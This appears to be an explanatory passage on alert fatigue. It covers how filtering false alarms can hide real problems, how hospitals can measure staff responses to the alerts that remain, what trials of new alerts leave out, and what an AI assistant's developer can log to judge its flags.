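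Suppose a tool reports 1,000 problems, of which 100 are real, and a filter removes 95 percent of the false reports. The table compares two such filters, using invented numbers.

| | No filter | Filter loses 5 real bugs | Filter loses 50 real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs shown | 100 | 95 | 50 |
| False reports shown | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 68% | 53% |

Programmers would probably welcome either filter, because most of the reports they saw would be right, but they couldn't tell from those reports that the second had hidden half of the bugs. To find out, someone has to check a sample of the discarded reports. About one in 18 of the second filter's discards is a real bug, so a sample of 100 would very likely reveal the problem.

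Reviewers must check many more discarded alerts to detect rarer problems. If they examine 300 and find no real problem, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. At that rate, removing an alert that used to appear 40,000 times a week would mean 400 missed problems a week.

### Do the remaining warnings work?

After removing needless alerts, a hospital needs to know whether staff respond better to the rest. It can choose from four main measures.

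| Measure | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A log of responses | Doesn't show whether overrides were right |
| Appropriate responses | Experts who read the charts | Slow, and experts can disagree |
| Errors prevented | A comparison without the alerts | Serious errors are rare |
| Response to test cases | Planted errors with known answers | People may behave differently in tests |

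The override rate is especially misleading after pruning. Suppose users override 90 of 100 alerts, and the hospital deletes 50 that they always overrode. They then override 40 of the remaining 50, so the rate falls from 90 to 80 percent although nobody has become more attentive. Liu and colleagues projected that their suggestions would raise acceptance rates by an average of 16.9 percent in relative terms, but they assumed that people would respond to the remaining alerts as before, so the projected increase comes entirely from removing alerts.

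A hospital can avoid this problem by having experts review the alerts and looking separately at those that were correct. If doctors acted on 40 percent of the correct alerts before the needless ones were removed and 60 percent afterwards, they are probably paying more attention.

Counting prevented errors comes closest to measuring what the hospital cares about, but it requires many cases and a comparison group, such as the one Penda created with its shadow mode. If a serious error occurs in one order in 1,000 and an alert prevents half of these errors, a study with 10,000 orders in each group would find, on average, 10 errors without the alert and 5 with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is easier to watch what doctors prescribe after the hospital reduces a particular alert, as *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* did, although other changes at the same time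 can also affect prescribing.

Airports can measure screeners' attention by recording how many fake weapons each one catches in scans. Because the airports know where the fake weapons are, they don't need experts to judge the screeners' responses or a real attack to test them. Anthropic's experiment with fake dangerous commands worked similarly.

An accounts department could test its bookkeeper by planting 50 wrong payments over a year. If she catches 40, her score is 80 percent, though with so few tests her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67 to 89 percent. The firm would need a way to stop any planted payment she missed, and a hospital would need to be even more careful with a planted overdose. The score may also be too high, because planted errors make mistakes more common, and people in Wolfe's experiments found common targets more easily than rare ones.

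### What trials of new alerts leave out

Hospitals would have fewer alerts to remove if they knew, before adding one, how it would affect responses to existing alerts. Trials seldom provide this information. *Design and implementation of Electronic Health Record Computerised Decision Support System (CDSS)* (Chen, Wilson and colleagues, 2024, preprint) reviewed 106 randomised trials of tools built into health records, 96 of which tested alerts. Only 14 measured alert fatigue or asked users about it, 6 mentioned the decision-support tools already in use at the site, and 3 reported monitoring the tool's performance throughout the trial. Some researchers may have collected this information without publishing it.

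An alert that works well in a clinic with five other alerts may achieve little in a hospital with 419. Trials that don't measure responses to existing alerts also leave out the credibility lost with each false alarm (K in the previous calculations). Of the 106 trials, 65 reported a positive main result. A hospital that adopted all 65 tools on that evidence would not know whether the last one still helped or had made the first 64 less effective.

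In 47 of the trials, researchers combined the tool with something else, such as staff training or regular feedback, which makes the tool's own effect hard to isolate. Chen and colleagues cite a diabetes tool whose use declined within a year after its incentives ended. Penda's clinicians might likewise pay less attention to red alerts if the coaching stopped.

### What can an AI developer log?

For each flag, the developer of an AI assistant can record the suspected mistake, the evidence shown, the estimated probability and what the user did next. The developer can also record possible mistakes that the assistant noticed but didn't mention because they fell below the threshold. Reviewers can check a sample of the flags for needless ones, and a sample of the unmentioned cases for mistakes that should have been flagged. They would still need another way to find mistakes that the assistant never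 noticed, such as planting errors or checking customers' later corrections.

People often explain themselves in a chat without a separate comment box. If the bookkeeper replies, "Yes, we agreed to pay ten months ahead," she has told the developer why the flag was needless. Suppose 40 of her 72 false alarms concern agreements like this. If the assistant stops flagging payments when a signed agreement covers the exact amount, she sees 40 flags instead of 80, and 8 of them are still right. The positive predictive value doubles from 10 to 20 percent. If the assistant instead stopped flagging payments to any supplier whose payments she usually approves, it would repeat the mistake of the filters trained on overrides and miss an extra zero added to one of those payments.

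A single chat contains much less information. It doesn't show how many flags the bookkeeper has dismissed this week, how many warnings she gets from other software, or how often the assistant's flags about similar payments are right. If she replies "go ahead", the assistant can't tell whether she checked the invoice. The chat will probably end before the supplier returns an overpayment. A developer could fill some of these gaps by linking conversations and asking customers which payments they later reversed, if customers agreed to share those records. The developer would need the customer's help to count the warnings from other software.
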